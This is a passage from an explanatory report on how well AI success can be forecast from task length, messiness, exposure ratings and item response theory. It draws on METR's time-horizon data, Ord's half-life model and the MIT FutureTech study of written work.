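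This evidence doesn't settle whether the tasks resemble paid work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are contrived, which would limit what a horizon means for the economy, and that METR timed too small and unrepresentative a group of people. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that decided the results for leading models in 2025. Having so few tasks made the results noisy, though the larger suite has reduced that noise. The topics of those 14 tasks were also public, so a company could train on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

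### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The logistic curve describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose a long task is a chain of small steps, and failing any one of them ruins the whole. If the chance of failure is the same for each minute of human working time, success falls exponentially, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

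P(success) = 2^(−*T*/*h*),

where *T* is the task's length and *h* is the 50% horizon, now also a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

The model has only one adjustable number, so data can contradict its predictions. Once the 50% horizon is known, the 80% horizon must be 0.322 times as long (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, which is close given the noise.

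Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much worse. Its 50% horizon on METR's older 170-task suite was 289 minutes. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be 289 × 0.322 = 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. If that estimate is right, Opus 4.5 was much less reliable on tasks of moderate length than a constant failure rate implies. The estimate may be too low, because METR reads it off a fitted curve, and failures on very easy tasks pull it down. When METR removed such failures for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon almost doubled. Doubling the estimate for Opus 4.5 would give 54 minutes, still well short of 93.

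Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a second number, *k*:

P(success) = 2^(−(*T*/*h*)^*k*).

A *k* of 1 gives the constant failure rate. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that hasn't failed in the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and 0.37 for humans. With *k* at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 minutes but still too long.

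The same curve can also arise when tasks have different failure rates, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose a hypothetical agent faces equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, with a constant failure rate on each kind. Its half-life is 30 minutes on the hard tasks and 8 hours on the easy ones. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds 25% of the time on the hard kind and 92% on the easy kind, or 58% overall. On eight-hour tasks, it almost never completes the hard kind but completes half of the easy kind, for 25% overall. A single constant rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict about 1% at eight hours. The overall curve falls more slowly because the failure rate varies between tasks, even though the agent never becomes more dependable partway through a task.

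Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't distinguish these explanations, no matter how precisely it is measured. Even a failure rate that *rises* during each task can produce METR's curve, given the right mix of tasks.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for AI. The invented agent succeeds on two-hour tasks 45% of the time overall, but it passes the same task twice in a row 36% of the time. If all two-hour tasks were equally hard for it, that figure would be 20%. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, against about 60% if runs were independent. Zhao used this agreement to test whether the failure rate rises or falls. For the five leading models on the older suite, the runs agreed too often for a failure rate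 that falls or stays constant. On the newer suite, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Both results rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. The agreement might also mean that human time is only a loose measure of how hard a task is for AI.

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. Where there are data, METR's logistic curve fits only slightly better than the Weibull. But at a success rate of 99%, which many employers would need, the Weibull gives a horizon only one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. The tests to date give no good reason to prefer either figure.

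### A flatter curve for written work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech asked the same question about a much wider range of work. They started from O\*NET's task statements and used GPT-4 to select the 63% for which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, each about 150 words long, with all the information needed to answer it. Models could reply in up to 700 words.

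The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 task instances, and tests 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation first confirmed that an instance was realistic. They then estimated how long it would take a person and rated five models' answers to it, without being told that AI had written them. The median estimate was 2.75 hours. The researchers excluded and replaced 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks and other signs of poor quality, and ended up with 60,845 ratings.

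The ratings run from 1 to 9 and describe how a hypothetical manager would judge the answer. From 1 to 3, most or all of the answer needs redoing. From 4 to 6, it is useful after editing. A 7 means the manager could use it unedited, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's. The success rate depends on the lowest rating counted as a success.

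| Success threshold | Success rate, all models | Slope per tenfold length | Projected success by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more (minimally sufficient) | 60% | −0.27 | 88–97% |
| 8 or more (average worker) | 49.7% | −0.26 | 85–96% |
| 9 (better than average) | 27% | −0.21 | 78–91% |

At the lowest threshold, the success rate is only six or seven percentage points lower for tasks that are ten times longer. Part of this difference arises because occupations with longer tasks also tend to have tasks that AI does worse. Among tasks in the same occupation, the slope is −0.17.

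Mertens and colleagues also calculated slopes for 22 job families. Eight of them show the range:

| Job family | Success rate | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | −0.34 | 0.08 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| Management | 56.0% | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | −0.14 | 0.07 |
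| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | +0.06 | 0.19 |
| Legal | 49.8% | +0.07 | 0.20 |

In 11 of the 22 families, success falls with task length by more than chance would explain. In the other 11, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the evidence against a steep slope is stronger in some families than in others. Healthcare practitioners have 5,235 ratings, so a true slope steeper than about −0.2 is unlikely, while legal work has only 600, so its true slope could easily be −0.3. The high success rate for installation and repair covers only the written side of those jobs, such as diagnosing a fault from a description.

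Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount, in log-odds, on short and long tasks. The leading models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The advantage of larger models over smaller ones, by contrast, was mostly on short tasks.

The 2030 projection extends this trend, in which the log-odds of success for leading models rose by 0.41 a year. A task with a 57% success rate in spring 2024 has log-odds of 0.28. Adding 0.41 a year until the start of 2030 brings the log-odds to about 2.6, which is a success rate of 93%. The range of 88% to 97% covers longer and shorter tasks.

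This calculation assumes that log-odds keep rising at the same rate and that the slope stays constant. It also leaves out the tasks that the GPT-4 screen rejected. Mertens and colleagues expect progress to slow because computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling, and they call their projection an upper bound. They got similar numbers with a different curve, which suggests that the choice of formula matters little but doesn't show that the trend will last. The forecast extends more than four years past the newest model in the data, roughly three times the length of the period used to estimate the trend.

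### What the slope does to a forecast

Mertens and colleagues applied their own method to METR's data and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope in their own data. The table starts from a task on which AI succeeds 60% of the time and shows the predicted success rates for shorter and longer tasks. The last column uses Ord's constant failure rate.

| Task length | Slope −0.27 | Slope −1.08 | Constant failure rate |
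|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as long | 66% | 82% | 95% |
| Same length | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 times as long | 53% | 34% | 0.6% |
| 100 times as long | 47% | 15% | 0% |

On the flat curve, success drops from 60% to 50% when tasks get about 32 times longer, compared with 2.4 times longer on the steep curve.

The slope of −1.08 may understate how steep METR's curves are. Kwa and colleagues report that individual models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which requires a slope between −1.8 and −2.3. The gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons implies a slope of about −1.35. The −1.08 slope could be shallower because combining strong and weak models in one curve tends to flatten it.

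Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a "crashing wave". As models improve, they quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding, and then do the same with longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues call the flat pattern a "rising tide", in which success rates rise slowly for tasks of every length. A translator would have several years of warning if AI followed the rising tide pattern, but little if it followed the crashing wave pattern.

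The slope also determines the doubling time, the figure that people quote most from this research. If log-odds rise by *g* a year, the length of task that AI can do at a fixed success rate doubles every

log₁₀(2) × |β| / *g* years.

Suppose the yearly improvement, *g*, is 0.36. With a slope of −0.27, the doubling time is 0.301 × 0.27/0.36 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months. With a slope of −1.08, it is 10.8 months. The doubling time is shorter with the flatter slope because, on a nearly flat curve, a tiny rise in success moves the point where the curve crosses 50% to much longer tasks.

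Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months for leading models, based on a slightly steeper slope (−0.31) and a slightly larger yearly gain (0.41). This is much shorter than METR's 207 days, but it doesn't show that AI is improving faster at office work than at software. At their strictest quality threshold, the doubling time is even shorter, at 1.6 months, although the failure rate takes longer to halve (3.2 to 4.5 years, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years at the lowest threshold). They recommend tracking the change in success rates rather than doubling times, which is good advice for anyone comparing kinds of work with different slopes.

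### Why the two studies disagree

METR's steeper slope doesn't seem to come mainly from its very short tasks, which AI nearly always passes and which have no equivalent in O\*NET. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope only went from −1.08 to −0.99. Combining many models doesn't seem to explain their own flat results either, since nearly all the models have flat curves individually.

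Errors in the estimated durations would flatten a curve, because some tasks labelled long would really be short. The MIT participants guessed how long each instance would take, most of them after seeing the AI's answers. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the guesses would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to flatten a slope of −1.08 to −0.27. METR's figures for its own estimates imply a typical error of about a factor of two. Survey participants are probably less careful than METR's researchers, so these errors may explain some of the gap between the two slopes, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

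How the tasks were selected could matter more. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones a language model would help with, and only instances that a model could answer in text from a short prompt. If long tasks fail this screening more often than short ones, the long tasks that remain are unusually easy for AI.

The self-contained prompts have a similar effect on each instance. Suppose a manager takes a week to review a company's suppliers, and spends most of it requesting quotes and chasing people who haven't replied. If the prompt already lists the quotes, perhaps an hour of thinking and writing is left. If the participant still reports a week, the survey records a week-long task, but the AI has done only the part that would take the manager an hour. METR's agents, by contrast, have to find things out and act over many steps, so errors have more chances to accumulate.

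The effect of the 700-word limit is harder to judge. Mertens and colleagues argue that it would lower scores most on long tasks, making the curve steeper. They also argue that it rarely mattered, since 84% of answers were under 600 words. But a task that can be answered in 600 words may not contain several days of work that an AI could get wrong. Readers may also find it hard to spot mistakes in a short answer to a problem that would take them days to solve, which would raise the scores on long tasks.

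Mertens and colleagues think the most important difference may be in the work itself. METR's tasks have definite right answers, and one bug can make a program fail, whereas a memo with one weak paragraph may still be usable. In the mathematical model behind their curve, the slope depends on how quickly the number of steps that must *all* go right grows with task length. That number may grow slowly for much office writing.

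Their own table casts doubt on the idea that subject matter alone explains the gap. Computer and mathematical jobs, the family closest to METR's tasks, have a slope of −0.29, close to the overall slope. In software work, success appears to fall steeply with task length when an agent carries out the task and a program checks the result, but only slightly when a model writes a short answer and a person reads it.

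Estimates from inside an AI company give slopes close to METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, which gives a slope of about −1.5. The figures for March (23% and 13%) give −2.3. Both slopes are rough, because each comes from only two groups of tasks and OpenAI estimated the lengths and the success rates. But the tasks come from real research rather than tests, so the steepness of METR's curve is unlikely to be just a product of artificial tasks.

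A forecaster should use the slope from the tests that most resemble the work. If an AI only has to translate a lease for someone to read, the flatter curve is the better guide, although most leases are longer than 700 words. If it also has to obtain missing pages, check terms with the landlord's lawyer and file the result, the steeper curve is safer. Nobody has yet tested the same tasks both as short written answers and as jobs that an agent carries out from start to finish, which would show how much of the difference in slope comes from the type of test.

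## Which other features of a task make AI performance easier or harder to predict?

Task length leaves a good deal of AI performance unexplained, even on METR's own tasks. Some of the rest depends on other features, such as whether an agent can check its answer and how much of the information it needs is in the instructions. These features can make a task harder for AI, make a forecast less certain, or both. The two effects are separate, because a forecast can be almost certain when a task is impossible for AI, as carrying a sofa upstairs was for ChatGPT in 2023. Forecasts are least certain when AI succeeds on about half of similar tasks, or when nobody has tested it on any.

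### METR's "messiness" scores

Kwa and colleagues noticed that AI agents struggled with the untidy conditions of ordinary work, and drew up a list of 16 such conditions. Two contractors and a researcher then went through METR's tasks of a minute or longer and gave each task one point for every condition that applied. The total is the task's messiness score. Six of the conditions are:

| Condition | When a task gets the point |
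|---|---|
| No way to check | The agent can't check its answer or score during the task without substantial work |
| Unstated requirements | An answer could meet the written instructions and still be useless for their purpose, and the scoring takes this into account |
| Missing information | The agent has to find out things it couldn't know beforehand |
| Changing surroundings | Something that affects success changes even if the agent does nothing |
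| Real-time coordination | The agent has to coordinate with other agents or services, or manage several processes at once |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weak but qualified person would probably have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their score in the first half of the work |

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

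For each extra point of messiness, agents' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. If agents succeed 60% of the time on tasks of a certain length and average messiness, they would succeed about 36% of the time on tasks of the same length that are three points messier. This linear trend can't continue for ten extra points, because the success rate would fall below zero, so it gives little guidance on the research paper.

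Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that remained after allowing for length, so knowing the score improves a forecast but leaves most of that uncertainty. Because the researchers added the conditions together, the result doesn't show which of them matter most. They also picked conditions they expected to trouble the models of the time. They warn that this may exaggerate the effect, and that the adjustment may work less well for much later models.

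AI had lower success rates on METR's messier tasks, but it improved on them about as fast as on the cleaner ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups. On this evidence, messiness delays AI's success on a task without preventing it, although none of METR's tasks were in the upper half of its messiness scale.

In one small experiment, making a task messier slowed people down but, counterintuitively, helped an AI. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and stopped naming the report that contained the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the instructions, which differed by one letter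 from the file's name, and then guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

### Checking, context and other people

Tasks seem to be harder for AI when there is no way to check results. Two of the tasks that were hardest for models relative to task length involved guessing a hidden mathematical function when every test of a guess was costly. In later work, METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when the scoring covers the quality of the whole result, not just what a program can test.

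Forecasts are also less certain when people have to judge the outcome, because they don't always agree. When Kwa and colleagues had people score AI-written changes to METR's software, different outside contractors' scores had a correlation of only 50% to 60%, compared with 88% to 91% for the people who maintained the software. Choosing experienced judges therefore removes much of this uncertainty, but it doesn't make the task easier for the AI.

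Unstated context can also mislead a forecaster. One of the software changes required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. A forecaster who relied on that time would have expected AI to succeed almost every time, but models failed in all 30 attempts. A contractor who didn't know the project took about an hour and a half. The contractor's time was the better guide to AI performance, as contractor times were for METR's other software fixes. The models had more knowledge of the general tools and techniques than contractors did, but had trouble with the wider context of the project.

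There is much less evidence about work with other people. None of the tasks in the 2025 paper required an agent to cooperate or compete with people or other agents, and none required a mouse. AI may turn out to be good at negotiating a lease with a landlord, for example, but the forecast is uncertain because these tests provide no success rate to extrapolate.

### How horizons differ between domains

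In a 2025 follow-up study, METR measured time horizons in many domains outside its usual software tasks. The horizons showed similar exponential growth, but their lengths differed greatly between domains, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Epoch AI gives the example of a set of simple computer-use tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. People succeeded about 73% of the time, and the best AI systems of the time a little over 40%. Yet AI could already find information in long texts that would take most people days to read.

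If the growth rate is the same everywhere, even a large difference in level is fairly easy to handle. The largest gap that METR reported between software and using a computer by sight was a factor of 100. That is 6.6 doublings, which take just under four years at 207 days each, so a forecaster could add four years to the software forecast.

Differences in growth rate affect the forecast more than differences in the initial horizon. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, and project a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the initial horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while making each doubling take twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

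Measured growth rates do differ:

| Tasks | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 2024 models | 143 days |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixes to open-source software) | about 70 days |
| Project Euler (mathematical problems solved by programming) | about 75 days |
| Questions answered without written-out reasoning, by category | 246 to 387 days |

The Project Euler figure comes from *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), and the last row from *Think Fast* (2026). A horizon that doubles every 75 days grows 29-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 387 days grows slightly less than twofold.

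Part of this spread comes from how researchers measured the tasks. The lengths for SWE-bench Verified are estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the software would need. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on four fixes labelled "less than 15 minutes", and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the easy tasks makes weaker, older models look worse than they were, so progress since then looks faster. The Project Euler trend is based on seven models released within a year, and several categories in *Think Fast* contain few tests. The bottom row covers models that can't reason in writing before they answer, which may slow their progress in any subject. Growth rates probably vary between domains, but these figures don't show by how much.

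### Predicting from a description of the task

Most tasks in the economy have no test results. For these, researchers have asked people or language models to read a description of the work and judge whether AI could do it.

Frey and Osborne's 2013 study is the best-known early attempt to predict whether an occupation can be automated from the skills it requires. According to Epoch AI, AI researchers judged how automatable 70 occupations were, and Frey and Osborne extrapolated those judgements to other occupations using nine skill ratings from O\*NET. They chose these ratings because they thought machines were weak in perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Telemarketers and insurance underwriters scored as highly automatable, and recreational therapists as hard to automate. The scores had no dates attached and depended on machines remaining weak in those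 three areas.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated individual tasks and work activities instead. *Science* published a version of the study in 2024. The raters had to put each task into one of three categories:

- **No exposure (E0).** A language model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- **Direct exposure (E1).** A chatbot such as ChatGPT could at least halve the time the task takes, at the same quality.
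- **Exposure with added software (E2).** A chatbot alone couldn't halve the time, but software built on a language model could.

"The same quality" means that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. The main score for an occupation, called beta, is the share of its tasks in E1 plus half the share in E2. If an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, with two in E1, four in E2 and four in E0, its beta is 40%. The average beta across occupations was 30% when people rated the tasks and 34% when GPT-4 did.

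The human raters were the researchers, who handled clearly physical activities, and contractors who had reviewed GPT models' output for OpenAI. They knew language models well but mostly didn't know the occupations. For 81% of tasks, the raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a chatbot alone was enough, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because each put only about 15% of tasks in that category. The correlation between their answers was 0.22. They agreed much better on whether a task had any exposure at all, with a correlation of 0.65.

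Ratings also depend on which model does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yin and co-authors repeated the exercise with three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models' ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that combine physical and mental work, and were closer for purely physical and purely linguistic work.

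This is some of the clearest evidence that a task can be hard for AI and still easy to predict. Raters can easily tell that a language model can't do purely physical work and is well suited to purely linguistic work. A site supervisor's job is harder to rate because it combines reading plans, walking round a building and persuading people to do things differently. Eloundou and colleagues also found that people and GPT-4 tended to disagree when rating meetings, negotiations and counselling. But raters who agree may still be wrong, because they may share a mistaken idea of the work.

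An exposure rating is a judgement about time saved with the language models of 2023 and software that developers could build on them. A high rating doesn't predict that AI will be able to do a task alone, that anyone will use it, or when either will happen. Eloundou and colleagues decline to predict a timeline. To turn the rating into a forecast, someone would have to add a date, a success threshold and a set of task instances.

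### Do the ratings match later use?

Since 2025, researchers have been able to compare such ratings with records of what people use AI for. The comparison is an imperfect test of a capability forecast, because use also depends on access, cost and demand, as *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) notes. People may also use AI for tasks it does badly.

Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, examined which features of a task are associated with heavy AI use. They used Anthropic data matching about four million conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each task from 1 to 10 on 35 characteristics, such as how repetitive it is and how much it depends on reading social cues.

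No task characteristic strongly predicted AI use. The best predictor was the need to generate ideas, which had a rank correlation of 0.17 with use and so accounts for about 3% of the variation in rank. People used AI slightly less for predictable and repetitive tasks, with correlations of about −0.13. All five measures of social skill had correlations near zero. Use was also concentrated in a few tasks, with 5% of them accounting for 59% of it.

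These correlations probably understate how much task features matter. The data cover 3,514 tasks, fewer than a fifth of O\*NET's list, and all of them had at least some use. The study therefore compares tasks with heavy and light Claude use and leaves out tasks with none. Use also depends on how many people do a task, which has nothing to do with how well AI does it.

Exposure ratings do only slightly better. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared language models' exposure ratings of public-sector tasks with how closely each task resembled one of 680 tasks for which people use Claude. The correlation was 0.28 for single tasks and 0.39 for whole job vacancies. It may be higher for whole vacancies because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out.

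Anthropic's measure of "observed exposure" can't serve as a stronger test of the beta ratings because it is partly based on them. Massenkoff and McCrory introduced the measure in a 2026 paper for Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported their finding that actual use in most sectors is a fraction of what AI could feasibly do. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a task scores zero if it has fewer than 100 queries or a beta rating below 0.5. Tasks that people use Claude for despite a low rating therefore count as unexposed, which guarantees some agreement between the measure and the ratings.

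Evidence from particular occupations is more informative. Epoch AI describes a study of online translators after Google introduced AI translation in 2016 and 2017. The value of their work fell by about 30% in the affected language pairs relative to others. The fall was mainly in routine translation, while "transcreation", a freer adaptation of the text, didn't decline. Routineness predicted the effect of that generation of AI quite well, but Agarwal and colleagues found slightly *less* use of Claude for routine tasks, though other software may already do much of that work. Even so, a forecaster who concluded from the translation study that creative work was safe would have been wrong about language models.

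AI can also improve performance on one task in a job and worsen it on another. Epoch AI reports an experiment in which management consultants using GPT-4 developed product ideas 25% faster and with over 40% higher quality. But GPT-4 reduced the rate of correct answers by 19% on a business problem that required them to combine figures with interviews. The researchers had designed that problem so that pasting the instructions into GPT-4 wouldn't solve it. Someone rating one-line descriptions of the two tasks could easily have judged both to be exposed to AI.

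### Sudden jumps in performance

All these methods depend on AI's abilities changing gradually enough to extrapolate. Some researchers have argued that new abilities can appear abruptly as models get larger, and Eloundou and colleagues list the discovery of "new emergent capabilities" as something that could change their ratings. If such jumps are common, past results on a task may give no warning that AI is about to succeed at it.

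Others reply that many apparent jumps come from how people score the tasks. Suppose a task requires getting ten independent steps right, and the chance of getting each one right is *p*. The chance of completing the task is then *p*¹⁰.

| Success on each step | Average steps right out of ten | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
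| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

On a task with 10 independent steps, when success on each step rises from 80% to 95%, success on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%. A forecaster who saw only whole-task passes and failures would see almost no change as success on each step rose from 60% to 70%, and then a rapid rise, while one who counted correct steps would see steady improvement throughout. The effect is stronger for longer chains. With 100 steps, going from 95% to 99% on each step raises success on the whole task from 0.6% to 37%.

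The rise is still real for anyone who needs the whole task done. A translated lease may be worthless to the tenant if nine clauses are correct and one is reversed. But the arithmetic shows that people could have predicted the rise if they had measured performance on each step.

Real agents don't fit the formula exactly, because they can notice and correct mistakes. If an agent gets 80% of steps right at first and repairs half of its errors, its accuracy rises to 90% per step, and it completes a ten-step task 35% of the time instead of 11%. Errors can also make later errors more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the later error rate of models that didn't reason before answering, while a model that did reason stayed fairly stable over 100 turns. This effect matters a great deal when the agent could have recovered from its first mistake,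 but not when that mistake was already fatal to the task.

Pass-or-fail scoring explains a jump in performance only if the underlying steps improved smoothly, but the steps can also improve suddenly. A model that can't take in images will fail every task that starts with a scanned document, and may do most of them as soon as its developer adds that ability. Better software around a model can have a similar effect. In the Project Euler study, giving a model tools and letting it work in repeated steps substantially lengthened its horizon without changing the model.

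Another real change is that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. In 12 of 31 failed runs that Kwa and colleagues examined, a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. This happened in only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1. A test of single steps, with no chance to try again, would not have shown that improvement.

Pass-or-fail scoring also doesn't seem to fully explain the faster growth of time horizons around 2024. OpenAI's o3 was well above the long-run trend, and it remained so when Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit. Scoring does affect the length of the horizons, however. With partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was nearly two hours instead of about one, because getting half marks on average is easier than matching a person half the time.

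Measuring the steps gives a forecaster earlier warning, but not always a precise forecast. If the forecaster expects a system to get between 85% and 95% of steps right next year, its success rate on the ten-step task could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

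## Can success be predicted on a single task that no AI has tried?

An AI system's average success rate doesn't show how predictable its result on a single task is. Suppose two systems each succeed on 60% of the same set of tasks. The erratic one has a 60% chance of passing any task on any attempt, while the consistent one always passes the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest. For the erratic system, the best possible forecast is 60% every time, which gives an expected Brier score (mean squared error) of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. For the consistent system, a forecaster who knows which tasks it passes can score a perfect 0. A forecaster who knows only the average would say 60% for both systems and score 0.24 on both.

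At least one real coding agent is much closer to the consistent system. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) analysed 45,769 software tasks that an agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted about five times each. The agent passed 49.8% of the tasks every time, failed 32.5% every time, and had mixed results on the other 17.7%. Its average success rate was 59%, so a forecaster who knew only that average would score about 0.24. Based on how much success rates varied between tasks, a forecaster who knew the rate for each task would score about 0.03. The true figure is probably slightly higher, because an agent that passes a task five times out of five might still fail on the sixth attempt.

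Most of the uncertainty is thus about which tasks the agent can do. The hard part is finding that out without running it.

### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, puts the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question on the same scale. Applied to AI, a common version of the formula is

log-odds of success = *c* × (*A* − *D*),

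where *A* is the system's ability, *D* is the task's difficulty and *c* is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A system whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if the discrimination is 1, and a 95% chance if it is 3.

Researchers normally estimate a task's difficulty from the results of systems that have tried it. If only the strongest five of 20 systems can translate a lease, that task is hard. A new task has no results, so forecasters have to estimate its difficulty from a description or something else they know about it. METR does a version of this when it predicts success from how long a task takes a person.

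In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of coding tasks from their descriptions, using four sets of tasks. They used a simpler formula with the same discrimination for every task. They calculated difficulties from published results, fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from a task's features, and tested it on held-back tasks. In one version, the features were a language model's ratings of each task on 15 questions, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easy the result is to verify.

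They measured accuracy by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Tasks in the test | Agent's average only | With ratings of the task | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
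| New tasks, GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Whole benchmark new, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark new, GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The upper bound comes from a model that had access to the results it was predicting. Predicting from an agent's average alone beats guessing because the data include strong and weak agents, and the strong ones succeed more often. The ratings closed about half of the gap between the average and the upper bound for SWE-bench Verified, and roughly a third in the other rows.

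These figures overstate how well the method would work on an untried task, because the ratings drew on each task's known solution and the tests that would score it. A forecaster usually has neither. When Ge and colleagues used ratings of the problem statement alone, the AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified. On GSO, where agents have to make programs run faster, it fell from 0.774 to 0.710, which is no better than using the agent's average.

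Al-Haque and Johnson found a larger drop. They predicted whether their agent would pass a task at least once, using the known solution, the code repository and the wording of the request. The AUROC was 0.863 and the Brier score was 0.129, compared with 0.219 for giving every task the same probability. With the wording alone, the AUROC was 0.599 and the Brier score was 0.214, barely better than giving every task the same probability. But they had measured features like pronouns per sentence and the nesting of clauses, so an engineer who read and understood the request might do much better. A wording feature was among the five biggest influences on the prediction for 70% of tasks with a middling chance of success, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks.

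The features of the repository, such as its size and number of folders, gave an AUROC of 0.839 without any information about the solution. A forecaster could use these features before anyone attempts the task. However, each repository had about 29 tasks and the researchers split the data by task, so for most test tasks, the training data probably included other tasks from the same repository. Predictions would probably be worse for a repository that wasn't in the training data.

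A new agent's results on familiar tasks are much easier to predict. For new combinations of a familiar language model and familiar agent software, Ge and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, close to the upper bound of 0.949. Their method can't predict the results of an entirely new language model.

### Demand scales and assessors

Features of a code repository can't be used to predict success on a task that involves a lease. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wanted features that would apply to any task that an AI can do in text. They wrote 18 scales for what a task demands, each running from 0 to "5 or above". The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people think, five areas of knowledge, how unusual the task is, and how long it takes a competent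 person. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all the scales. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people who rated a sample.

Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences. The researchers calculated this using only questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge. Adding harder questions to the test would lower the model's average score but should leave its ability about the same. Unlike in item response theory, the ability also doesn't depend on which other models they tested.

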